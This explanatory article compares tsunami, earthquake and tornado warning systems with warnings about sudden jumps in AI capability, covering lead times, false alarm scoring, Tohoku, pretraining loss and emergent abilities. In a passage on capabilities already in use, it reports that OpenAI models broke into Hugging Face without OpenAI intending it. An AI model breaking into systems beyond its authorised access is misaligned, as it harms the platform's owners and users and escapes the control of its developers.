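# What tsunami and severe weather warnings can teach about warning of sudden AI risks

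## What is a short-notice warning, and what would one about AI be?

A short-notice warning is a message that a danger is about to arrive, ideally sent early enough for people to protect themselves. Tsunami centres, weather services and earthquake networks routinely issue such warnings seconds, minutes or hours ahead, and researchers have spent decades studying when people heed them. Warnings about sudden advances in artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer. During 2026, AI developers and governments warned several times that AI systems had gained, or would soon gain, abilities that could do serious harm, mainly breaking into computers and breaking the cryptography that protects them. Research on tornado and tsunami warnings can help with AI warnings where the reasons those warnings work or fail have some counterpart in AI.

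### One warning, from radar to household

On 22 May 2011, forecasters at the National Weather Service office in Springfield, Missouri, were following a line of storms near the Kansas border. At 5:17 pm, using two radars, they issued a tornado warning that covered all of Joplin, a city of about 50,000 people. The tornado touched down just outside the city at 5:34 and was wrecking its western edge by 5:38. It killed 159 people directly and injured more than 1,000. The National Weather Service's *NWS Central Region Service Assessment Joplin, Missouri, Tornado* (2011), which drew on nearly 100 interviews, traces the warning from the radar screen to the people in the tornado's path.

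One man heard sirens at 5:11, six minutes before forecasters issued the warning that applied to him. The local emergency manager had sounded them mainly because of funnel clouds over Kansas. The man turned to his television, where an automatic weather-radio message reported a tornado about seven miles to the north. That message came from a warning that forecasters had issued at 5:09 for a different storm. He went out on the porch with his family and had a cigar, since it looked like a regular thunderstorm. When the sirens sounded again about 27 minutes after the first time, he went in and checked the local stations. They showed several counties under tornado warnings, but normal programmes were still running, and he thought the danger was still to the north. Then his wife yelled "basement". He grabbed the cat and told his son to put his shoes on, and the tornado destroyed the house as they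 reached the top of the basement stairs.

The steps between the radar and those stairs form a warning chain. Someone detects a danger, decides to warn and sends a message; someone else receives it, believes it and takes protective action, which for a tornado means sheltering. The forecasters issued their warning 17 minutes before the tornado touched down, an interval called the lead time. The first problem was how the warning was sent. Forecasters draw a tornado warning as a polygon around one storm, but weather radio alerted whole counties, so Jasper County received two alerts within ten minutes for two different storms. The man's account mentions only the first. His delay was typical, as most of the residents the team interviewed waited for some further sign before they sheltered.

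The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) treats the same process as a system that must be in place before any storm. UNDRR's *Early warning system*, the official UN definition, has four elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication, and the capacity to respond. A failure in any one of them can make the whole system fail. Joplin was strong in monitoring but weaker in the other three. Many residents knew too little about the risk and believed that storms always missed the town. Two storms were mixed up in the communications. The capacity to respond was limited because basements are uncommon in the area, and some people who took the best shelter they had were probably in places where no one could have survived.

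Researchers at University College London are wary of picturing warning as a chain with the public at the far end. In Anticipation Hub's *Warnings as Social Processes*, they object to the term "last mile", meaning the final stretch from the issuing body to the people who must act, because it suggests that experts can perfect a system first and connect it to people afterwards. They would start with what people need and are able to do, years before a hurricane appears. Joplin partly supports their view, because information also moved up the chain there. Forecasters got their first confirmation of a tornado on the ground from trained spotters outdoors. The chain is still useful for locating a failure, as long as nobody assumes in advance that the public is at fault.

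### How much notice people get

Earthquake alerts give the least warning time. ShakeAlert, which covers the US West Coast, detects the first seismic waves and sends a message about 4 to 20 seconds after the earthquake begins. McGuire, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Warning Times from the ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System*, calculated that people in the Pacific Northwest would usually have a few seconds before strong shaking. In a great offshore earthquake, some would have tens of seconds, and those far from the epicentre would have 50 to 80 seconds. People close to the epicentre get no warning. If the system had been running during the 2001 Nisqually earthquake, it would have sent its first message just before the first waves reached downtown Seattle, and about 14 seconds before the shaking there peaked.

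Tornado warnings give people minutes of notice. From October 2007 to April 2011, the US average was 12.5 minutes, and nearly 18 for tornadoes in the top three of the six damage classes. Recent averages appear to be lower. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) found that the service had consistently fallen short of its 13-minute goal since 2011. It also found that two ways of measuring lead time differed by 0.85 minutes, or 12%, which implies an average of only seven or eight minutes since 2017. Lead times may become longer. *2025 in a Flash* (National Severe Storms Laboratory, 2026) credits Warn-on-Forecast, a system in demonstration use since 2025, with lead times of up to two hours.

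The time available for a warning varies most for tsunamis. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a local tsunami, which starts near the coast it hits, may arrive in less than an hour, sometimes in minutes, while one from a distant source usually takes at least three hours. Waves from Chile take about 13 hours to reach Southern California. The same tsunami can be local for Alaska and distant for Hawaii.

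Lead time therefore depends on where a person is as well as on when the warning is issued. In December 2022 a tornado in the Dallas–Fort Worth area had been on the ground for seven minutes before forecasters warned of it, so the lead time before touchdown was zero. But the tornado lasted 16 minutes, and people at the end of its track had about nine minutes' notice. The official lead time, which is averaged over every minute of the track, was 2.65 minutes.

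### Watch and warning

Joplin had been under a tornado watch since 1:30 pm, about four hours before the tornado came. The National Weather Service's Storm Prediction Center issues a watch, often for many counties at once, when conditions favour tornadoes. People under a watch should review their plans and be ready to move. The local forecast office issues a warning when a spotter has seen a tornado or radar indicates one. A warning covers an area about the size of a city or a small county, and people inside it should shelter at once. A tornado emergency ranks above both and is for a violent tornado already on the ground. Joplin never got one, because the tornado had crossed much of the city before the forecasters realised how big it was.

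The two levels let forecasters alert people early without claiming more than they know. A watch requires little of the people who receive it, so forecasters can issue one on weaker evidence.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Weather services score their warnings afterwards. Suppose an office tracks 100 storms in a season and issues warnings for ten. Four of those ten produce a tornado, and one more tornado occurs without a warning.

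| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit: 4 | False alarm: 6 |
| **No warning** | Miss: 1 | Correct silence: 89 |

Two figures come out of the table, by formulas that Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, set out. The false alarm ratio (FAR) is the share of warnings that no tornado followed:

FAR = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

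The probability of detection (POD) is the share of tornadoes that had a warning:

POD = hits ÷ (hits + misses) = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

Someone who has just received a warning needs to know the false alarm ratio (FAR), while someone deciding whether to rely on the service at all needs the probability of detection (POD). Neither figure includes the 89 harmless storms that correctly received no warning, so a thousand more like them would not change either one.

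The real numbers are worse than the invented ones. In the three and a half years before Joplin, the national FAR was 76% and the POD 70%, although forecasters warned of 94% of the strongest tornadoes. The current goals are a FAR of at most 71% and a POD of at least 72%. A warning counts as a false alarm even if a tornado touches down just outside the polygon or just after the warning expires, though a family a mile away may well remember it as a good call. This scoring requires every warning to have a boundary, an expiry time and an event that somebody can check.

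### Warnings about AI

The danger in the AI case is a capability jump, which is a gain in what AI systems can do that is large and fast compared with the time others need to prepare for it. The definition is deliberately relative, since a new skill at finding software flaws may be a jump for a hospital that needs months to update its machines but only a nuisance for a company that updates its own overnight.

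It is also narrower than what theorists call takeoff, the passage from human-level to superintelligent AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes how the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides takeoff into slow (decades to centuries), moderate (months to years) and fast (minutes to days). A jump in a single skill can happen during any of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes specific abilities that appeared abruptly while overall performance rose steadily. For instance, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

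A warning about a capability jump can make one of three claims, and they differ in who knows first and who is in danger.

**A jump may come.** In June 2026, intelligence bodies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI-powered cyberattacks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes them as saying, "The timeline is not years, it is months." In August, the signatories of an industry letter predicted more numerous and more complicated AI attacks in the months ahead (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Strictly speaking, nobody knows of the danger before anyone else. Agencies and developers infer it from trends and from what current models can do, and nearly everyone who depends on software is at risk. These warnings are the closest thing AI has to a tornado watch, but they have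 no boundary or expiry time, so they are very hard to score as hits or false alarms.

**A developer has found a dangerous capability in an unreleased model.** On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic had earlier issued the same kind of warning about Claude Mythos Preview, which it showed at launch could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. In such cases the developer knows first and chooses what to tell outsiders. The two companies promptly told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose and when, before telling the public. Everyone who relies on the affected cryptography is at risk, though the companies say the risk is not immediate. The lead time lasts until someone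 hostile finds the same weaknesses, and no one can say how long that will take. The companies pointed out that there are also laboratories outside the United States.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a permanent coordinator for this situation, who would collect evidence of dangerous abilities from whoever found them, under mandatory or voluntary reporting, and pass the important cases to defenders. The coordinator would do roughly the job of a tsunami centre. The large difference is that a tsunami centre has its own instruments, while the coordinator would depend on reports from others.

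**The ability is already in use in the outside world.** In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though OpenAI had not intended it. OpenAI said in August that it could have reacted sooner. The victim or the developer may be the first to know, or the attacker if the attack is deliberate. The first victim has no lead time, like someone at an earthquake's epicentre. But a late warning can still be very useful to others vulnerable to the same method, as it can to people at the far end of the Dallas tornado's track.

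It is much less settled how people should respond to these warnings than to storm warnings. A tornado warning comes with instructions to go to an interior room on the lowest floor, away from windows. The December statement also included an instruction to move quickly to newer cryptographic standards without the same weaknesses. For AI emergencies in general, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) found no existing resource that matches a wide range of scenarios to the response each would require. Incident databases sort failures by cause and harm but don't include remedies.

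### When a finding carries over

A finding about storms or tsunamis carries over to AI if its cause is also present in the AI case. Resemblance alone is too weak a test, because almost any two warnings are alike in some way. The man in Joplin misjudged his danger because a siren gave him no details and the details he then found were about another storm. A security team that receives a vague notice in the same week as several others can make the same mistake, so that lesson carries over. A distant tsunami allows hours of notice because the wave has to cross an ocean. An attack through a software flaw has no comparable travel time, so planners have no reason to expect hours of notice.

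The test is sometimes inconclusive. Bewley and colleagues found that forecast offices with similar numbers of tornadoes differed widely in false alarm ratio, probability of detection and lead time, but could not explain why. Until someone does, we can't use the result to decide how to staff or train a body that warns about AI.

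## Where do tsunami and storm warnings get their warning time?

Undersea earthquakes cause most tsunamis. Scientists cannot predict the earthquake, but its vibrations travel through rock much faster than the tsunami travels through water, so a warning centre can learn of the danger before the wave reaches the shore. Tornado forecasters get a few minutes of warning because the parent storm often starts to rotate before a tornado forms.

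### The race between two waves

Seismic waves travel at several kilometres per second, and the fastest cover about eight. A tsunami in the open ocean is much slower, and its speed depends on the depth of the water:

speed = √(g × depth)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². In water 4,000 m deep, a typical depth for the open Pacific, the wave moves at √(9.81 × 4,000) ≈ 198 m/s, or about 710 km/h. It takes about 84 minutes to reach a coast 1,000 km away. A seismic wave covers the same distance in about two minutes, so people on that coast could have up to 82 minutes' notice if someone recognised the danger and warned them instantly.

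For a coast 100 km from the source, the same calculation gives 13 seconds for the seismic wave and 8.4 minutes for the tsunami. Real tsunamis usually take longer because they slow down as the water gets shallower towards land. If the last 50 km were a shelf 200 m deep, the tsunami would cross it at 44 m/s and reach the shore about 23 minutes after the earthquake. The ratio between the two speeds also depends on depth. NOAA's *Tsunami Warning Centers* puts seismic waves at about 100 times the speed of tsunamis, which is right for water about 650 m deep. In 4,000 m of water, the ratio is about 40.

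Every minute a centre spends on analysis shortens this margin. A centre that took ten minutes to send its first message would use about an eighth of the time available to the distant coast and almost half of the 23 minutes available to the near coast. If the water were deep all the way to the near shore, the wave would arrive before the message.

### What a tsunami centre does

The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii, which has served countries around the Pacific since 1965, typically takes ten minutes to send its first message after an earthquake. UNESCO/IOC's *User's Guide for the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center Enhanced Products* (2014), a manual for the governments that receive these messages, describes the center's steps.

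About two minutes after a large earthquake, vibrations reach the nearest seismic stations and set off alarms at the warning centre. By the eighth minute the analysts have a first estimate of the earthquake's location, depth and magnitude. By the tenth they send a message based on a few simple rules. If the earthquake was 100 km deep or more, or too far inland, they report no tsunami threat. For a shallow earthquake under the sea, the threatened area grows with the magnitude. It covers coasts within 300 km at magnitude 7.1 to 7.5, coasts within 1,000 km at 7.6 to 7.8, and coasts a tsunami could reach within three hours at 7.9 or above. The message gives no wave heights, because the analysts don't yet know enough to calculate them.

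At about 25 minutes, a fuller analysis of the seismic waves shows how the fault moved, which matters because two earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 can produce waves that differ in height by a factor of two or more if their faults moved differently. An error of 0.2 in the magnitude also changes the forecast height by a factor of two. The analysts feed the result into a computer model, which runs for about ten minutes, and at 40 minutes the centre sends out forecast heights for each stretch of coast.

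The last part of that forecast uses an approximation called Green's law. As a tsunami enters shallow water it slows down and grows taller:

height at the coast = height offshore × (offshore depth ÷ coastal depth)^¼

The centre sets the coastal depth at 1 m, so a half-metre wave in water 1,000 m deep becomes a 2.8-metre wave at the shore. The law assumes a straight, open coast. It can underestimate the wave in a harbour where the water sloshes back and forth, and overestimate it at a small island.

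Countries close to the faults can't wait even ten minutes for a warning. US centres usually send their first messages for US and Canadian coasts within five minutes. Japan aims for three, which is too little time to simulate a tsunami, so the Japan Meteorological Agency ran its simulations in advance. Its database holds more than 100,000 of them, according to *First Results of the 2011 Off the Pacific Coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (2011). When an earthquake strikes, the system finds the stored cases that best match its location and magnitude, and the agency uses them to forecast tsunami heights and arrival times for 66 stretches of coast.

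These first estimates describe the earthquake, so analysts need measurements from the sea to find out whether there is a tsunami. The United States has 39 deep-ocean stations that measure pressure on the sea floor. The pressure rises as a tsunami passes because the water above gets deeper. Gauges on harbour piers measure the wave when it reaches land. NOAA says detection normally takes between five minutes and two hours, depending on how far the source is from the nearest instrument. Analysts then compare the measurements with the forecast and confirm, adjust or cancel the warning. The Pacific centre sends a final message once most areas are out of danger, but waves can linger in bays and around islands, so local officials decide when people can go home.

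A centre that warns first and measures afterwards will issue many false alarms. Until 2014 the Pacific centre set its alert levels without real-time forecasts of wave height, and most places it warned were not hit by a destructive tsunami.

### Tohoku, 2011

On 11 March 2011, the first estimate in this procedure was much too low. An earthquake struck off Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan, at 14:46, and the Japan Meteorological Agency issued a tsunami warning on time, at 14:49. It based the warning on an estimated magnitude of 7.9. The final figure was 9.0, which means the earthquake released roughly 45 times as much energy.

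The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) traces the error to the quick method. To get a magnitude within three minutes, the agency measured seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. The very largest earthquakes produce much stronger long-period waves than smaller ones do, but their short-period waves are almost the same, so the method underestimates their magnitude. The estimate of 7.9 did not look suspicious, because researchers had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that region. A better method normally gives an answer after about 15 minutes, but the shaking had driven most of the necessary seismometers in Japan off the scale. The agency changed its forecast after a GPS buoy 10 km off the city of Kamaishi recorded a rapid rise in the water at about 15:10.

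| Prefecture | Forecast at 14:50 | Forecast at 15:14 | Forecast at 15:31 | Highest gauge reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwate | 3 m | 6 m | over 10 m | at least 8.5 m |
| Miyagi | 6 m | over 10 m | over 10 m | at least 8.6 m |
| Fukushima | 3 m | 6 m | over 10 m | at least 9.3 m |

The gauge readings are minimums because the tsunami damaged the gauges or washed them away. At Ofunato, in Iwate, it left traces up to 16 m high.

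About 20,000 people died or went missing, and nobody knows how many would have lived if the first forecast had been right. After an inquiry, the agency judged that the low figures may have led some people to believe that the seawalls would hold, and that announcing the first small waves as they came in, some only 0.2 m high, may have persuaded people to delay or break off their evacuation. The first upgrade came 28 minutes after the earthquake, when the tsunami had already passed a buoy 10 km from land. Some people may have heard neither the first forecast nor the upgrade. An official in Iwaki, where around 460 residents died, said that many people could not hear the broadcasts and that many went back after the first wave, according to the South China Morning Post's *Lessons from Japan's 2011 tsunami help save lives in latest earthquake*.

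According to Segawa's *Correct magnitude of March 11 quake not used in tsunami warnings*, a report for the newspaper The Asahi Shimbun, one of the agency's observatories calculated the correct magnitude of 9.0 ten minutes after the earthquake, but nobody used it to revise the early warnings. The agency, however, says that it could not calculate a reliable magnitude within 15 minutes and reached 8.8 only after about 50. If the newspaper is right, passing on the result was as much of a problem as calculating it.

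Since March 2013, if quick checks suggest that an earthquake may be larger than first estimated, the agency has assumed the largest magnitude it considers possible in that area. Its first warning then describes the expected waves as "Huge" or "High", and heights in metres follow about 15 minutes later. During a major warning, it no longer publishes small early readings and says only that it is "currently observing". The agency reasons that a power cut may stop the second message from arriving, so the first must not understate the danger. The Pacific centre's rules already allow for an underestimated magnitude, since its first message covers the same threatened area whether the estimate is 7.9 or 9.0.

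### Tsunamis without a large earthquake

Warning systems that rely on detecting earthquakes can miss tsunamis with other causes. On 22 December 2018, part of Anak Krakatau, a volcano in Indonesia's Sunda Strait, collapsed into the sea. The waves reached the coasts of Java and Sumatra about half an hour later and killed more than 400 people. There was no official warning because Indonesia's system relied on detecting strong earthquakes, and the collapse did not produce one. Officials at first mistook the flooding for a high tide. Half an hour is more than many coasts get after a nearby earthquake, so there was time to warn people, but no instrument was in place to trigger a warning.

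The speed calculation also failed for the eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai on 15 January 2022. Seismologists rated the shaking at magnitude 5.8, well below the 6.5 at which the Pacific centre's 2014 rules call for a message. The explosion sent a pressure wave through the air at more than 300 m/s, which disturbed the sea as it passed. A tsunami in water 4,000 m deep takes about 11 hours to travel the roughly 8,000 km to Japan, but the pressure wave took only about seven. The Japan Meteorological Agency had expected slight changes in sea level and no damage. It issued a tsunami warning shortly after midnight, when a gauge in the south of the country had already measured a wave of more than a metre.

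The agency had noted part of this weakness in 2013, when it wrote that magnitude is a poor guide to tsunamis from seabed landslides. It was developing forecasts from offshore gauges, which can detect a tsunami whatever caused it. But the wave has to reach a gauge first, so these forecasts give less warning than seismometers do.

### Minutes from a rotating storm

Tornadoes are too small and form too quickly for forecasters to predict hours ahead when they will arrive, so forecasters look for signs in the storms that produce them. Most strong tornadoes come from supercells, thunderstorms with a rotating column of rising air several kilometres wide. Doppler radar measures how fast rain and hail are moving towards or away from the antenna. If fast motion towards the antenna appears right beside fast motion away from it, the air there is rotating, and a forecaster may issue a warning before a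 tornado touches the ground.

Most rotating storms never produce a tornado. The rotation that radar detects is often a kilometre or more above the ground, and a tornado forms only if air near the ground also starts to spin and rising air stretches it into a narrow, fast column. Small differences in temperature and humidity can prevent this. For example, the air flowing out of the storm's rain may be too cold and heavy to rise. Radar is little help with this lowest layer because the beam climbs away from the curving ground. At 100 km from the antenna, even the lowest beam is about 1.5 km up. Forecasters can either warn about many storms that never produce a tornado or wait for firmer evidence, such as a spotter's report or debris on the radar, which comes only after the tornado has touched down.

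The share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60% after the National Weather Service installed Doppler radar, according to earlier research cited in Black and Ashley's *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings*. Black and Ashley matched deaths from 1986 to 2007 with the warnings then in force. Of 1,136 tornado deaths, 23.7% happened without a warning, most of them before the mid-1990s, when the service was modernising. The share was 53.2% for the 532 deaths from other thunderstorm winds, and it stayed fairly high throughout the period.

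Even a clear signal does not always lead to a warning. In *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, the meteorologist Gerard (2026) describes a storm near San Mateo, New Mexico, that October, when radar showed a clear sign of tornado debris but forecasters had not issued a warning. He does not think recent budget and staffing cuts specifically explain such problems.

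### Warning on a forecast

Average lead times have stopped improving under this approach of warning on detection, according to the NOAA National Severe Storms Laboratory, which is developing Warn-on-Forecast as an alternative. The system runs a group of detailed weather models side by side and uses the spread of their results to estimate how likely a hazard is. It predicts individual thunderstorms up to six hours ahead and updates its predictions every half hour. In *The Warn-on-Forecast System*, the laboratory places the system in the gap between a watch and a warning.

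The experimental system gave 75 minutes of lead time before a violent tornado struck Greenfield, Iowa, on 21 May 2024 and killed five people, according to *Science impact*, a US government article. In March 2025, forecasters used the system to alert first responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado. But these are individual successes, and they don't show how often the system gives a high probability and no tornado follows. The Missouri alert went to local responders, who can act on weaker evidence than the public needs.

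The National Severe Storms Laboratory is also testing a version that uses AI instead of the conventional weather models. In 2025 trials its accuracy ratings were similar, and it can run up to ten times faster. More notice may not always save more lives, as some research found the greatest benefit at 10 to 15 minutes of warning.

### How good US tornado warnings are now

The National Weather Service issues about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*. Roughly 2,000 of them are false alarms. Claims Journal (2017) reported that the false alarm ratio was about 76% in the decade before May 2007 and about 73% in the decade after. More recently, the ratio has stayed close to the official limit of 71%, which the service met in nine of the 12 fiscal years from 2011 to 2022.

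The other two measures have got worse. The service has missed its goal (now 72%) for the probability of detection (POD) every year since 2011, and NOAA has published yearly figures as low as 57%. Average lead time fell from 13 minutes in 2008 to nine in 2016, and has since been nearer seven or eight.

The change that lowered the false alarm ratio may also have reduced detection and lead time. Bewley and colleagues could not establish why those two declined, but they cite research that fits one explanation. After the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, including Joplin's, forecasters seem to have wanted stronger evidence before issuing a warning, to avoid false alarms. As a result, they issued fewer warnings, more tornadoes arrived without one, and people had less time to shelter.

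*Tornado-forecast system can increase warning lead times, study finds* (Lynch, 2026) gives a current average lead time of about 15 minutes for tornado warnings, about twice the official average. Part of the difference may be that the official method counts a tornado without a warning as zero minutes. If forecasters warned of 60% of tornadoes and the overall average was eight minutes, the average for tornadoes with a warning would be about 13 minutes. The official figure also rises by 30 seconds for every extra minute that a fully warned tornado lasts, regardless of the forecaster's skill.

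Strong tornadoes get more warning than weaker ones. Bewley and colleagues found that the service has met its 13-minute goal for the top three damage classes since 2008. But only about 44 of the 1,400 or so tornadoes in an average year fall in those classes, so the average warning time mostly reflects the weaker ones.

### What the hazards make possible

Much of the warning time for tsunamis and storms comes from the hazards themselves. An undersea earthquake sends out a signal that travels faster than the tsunami, and a supercell usually rotates before it produces a tornado. People had no warning of the Anak Krakatau tsunami, even though the wave was no faster than usual, because the warning system was designed to detect a different signal.

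Scientists also know the physical laws that govern how a tsunami moves. They can calculate when it will reach Hawaii before any instrument in the sea has measured it, and the same calculation will work next year. Thunderstorms are much harder to predict, but computer models can still use physical laws to simulate them a few hours ahead. Both dangers are also limited to certain places. A tsunami threatens only coasts, and a tornado warning covers only a small area. Everyone outside can carry on as normal, so a service can warn often without causing too much disruption.

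Tornadoes are common enough for a national weather service to check its methods against hundreds of new cases every year. Great tsunamis are rare, so warning centres use simulations instead, which are only as good as the earthquake estimates put into them. The 2011 earthquake was larger than any that instruments had recorded in Japan, and because a smaller one was expected, a magnitude estimate that was too low seemed correct.

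A warning does not make a tsunami or tornado speed up or move toward a less protected area, so publishing a forecast cannot make the hazard itself more dangerous. When the Japan Meteorological Agency withholds small wave readings, it does so only because of how people might respond.

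## What can be seen before an AI capability jump?

Building a new AI model takes months, and evidence about it appears at every stage. The company builds data centres, the model gets better at predicting text during training, and before release testers find out what it can do. Outsiders then compare the released version with earlier ones and project the trend forward. Most of this evidence is about how capable AI systems will be overall. Only tests of the model itself can show that it has a particular dangerous ability, and by then the ability already exists.

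### Computing power under construction

Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, housed in large data centres that usually take a year or more to build. Planning applications, power contracts and satellite images reveal this construction, so anyone can estimate roughly how much computing power a company will have a year or two ahead. This signal comes earlier than any other and is available to more people.

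Tracking computing power can miss progress because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text improved the models as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power would have, and better model design as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about one forty-fourth of the computing power. The experiments were tiny by leading developers' standards, so the figures may differ for large models.

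A count of chips also doesn't show whether a company will use them to train a new model or to serve more customers. Even a perfect forecast of computing power wouldn't indicate whether the next model will be good at chemistry, hacking or neither.

### Pretraining loss

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage. The model reads text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is an average over many tokens:

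loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

Until recently, outsiders rarely saw these figures for leading models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published them for the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress. The table gives the main loss figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming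 that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| | Loss | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

The evaluation group METR then examined how fast the loss was falling by fitting two straight lines to the data for 13 models (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR now estimates the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 in about five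 months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

Researchers disagree about what caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up within months. If so, OpenAI's computing power was also a misleading signal, since it would have suggested better pretraining than the company achieved before it caught up. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports this concern and doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

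Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, so a fault in OpenAI's measurements is unlikely to explain all of the change. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, which makes gw's account of a company catching up plausible. However, the two companies used different test data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

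Developers know a model's loss before the model is finished, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that they can use it to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. That can give them weeks or months of notice. Outsiders get only as much notice as developers allow. OpenAI's data included an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the public learned in November that a stronger model existed, but little about what it could do.

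The largest gap in this signal is the second stage of training, which loss does not measure. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone who watched only the loss during those years would have thought OpenAI had stalled, even though it had developed models that could reason through long problems.

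In 2026, by contrast, loss fell much faster, but two broad measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the METR Capability Index, showed no matching speed-up. Three METR researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better can raise test scores while loss stays much the same.

### Why a smooth fall in loss can hide a jump

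Even without reinforcement learning, a steady fall in loss could accompany a sudden gain in ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the model's loss on each step is the same, its chance of finishing the task is:

chance of success = e^(−50 × loss per step)

As the loss per step falls evenly from 0.10 to 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, the chance of success rises from 0.7% to 1.8%, 5%, 13.5% and 37%. A tester who tried the task 20 times at each level would probably see no successes at the highest loss and about seven at the lowest.

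Averaging the loss can hide a jump even more completely. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a rare skill, and that the model's probability for the right token in those cases rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.00045. OpenAI's loss has been falling by about that much every day since February 2026, so nobody could tell from the loss curve that the model had learned the skill.

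In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen followed five training runs and recorded how well the models predicted a million tokens they had not seen. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, in surprisingly similar ways across runs. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) found that improvement on some examples can make a model worse at others, so these changes partly cancel out in the average.

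A developer could look for sudden changes by tracking loss separately on specific kinds of text, such as text about software vulnerabilities, but would have to choose the right kinds in advance.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued about whether such jumps were real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They listed dozens of tasks on which models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. They argued that nobody could have predicted these gains by extrapolating from the smaller models.

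Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. If a tester marks a sum correct only when every digit is right, scores stay near zero and then rise sharply, as in the 50-step task. With partial credit for each correct digit, the same models improve smoothly. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

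This argument is a good one about how models learn, but it is less reassuring to anyone who must issue warnings. A cyberattack with one wrong step may fail completely, so a score without partial credit can be the right measure of danger. Partial credit can still reveal progress before the first success, if testers are already measuring the relevant task.

Later work revived part of the original claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports that on some tasks, models stay at chance level until their pretraining loss falls below a certain threshold. This held across model sizes, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Researchers can use such a threshold to predict when other models will cross it, but only after one model has done so. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about OpenAI's figures, writing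 that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in *Don't Worry About the Vase*).

### Benchmarks and the length of tasks

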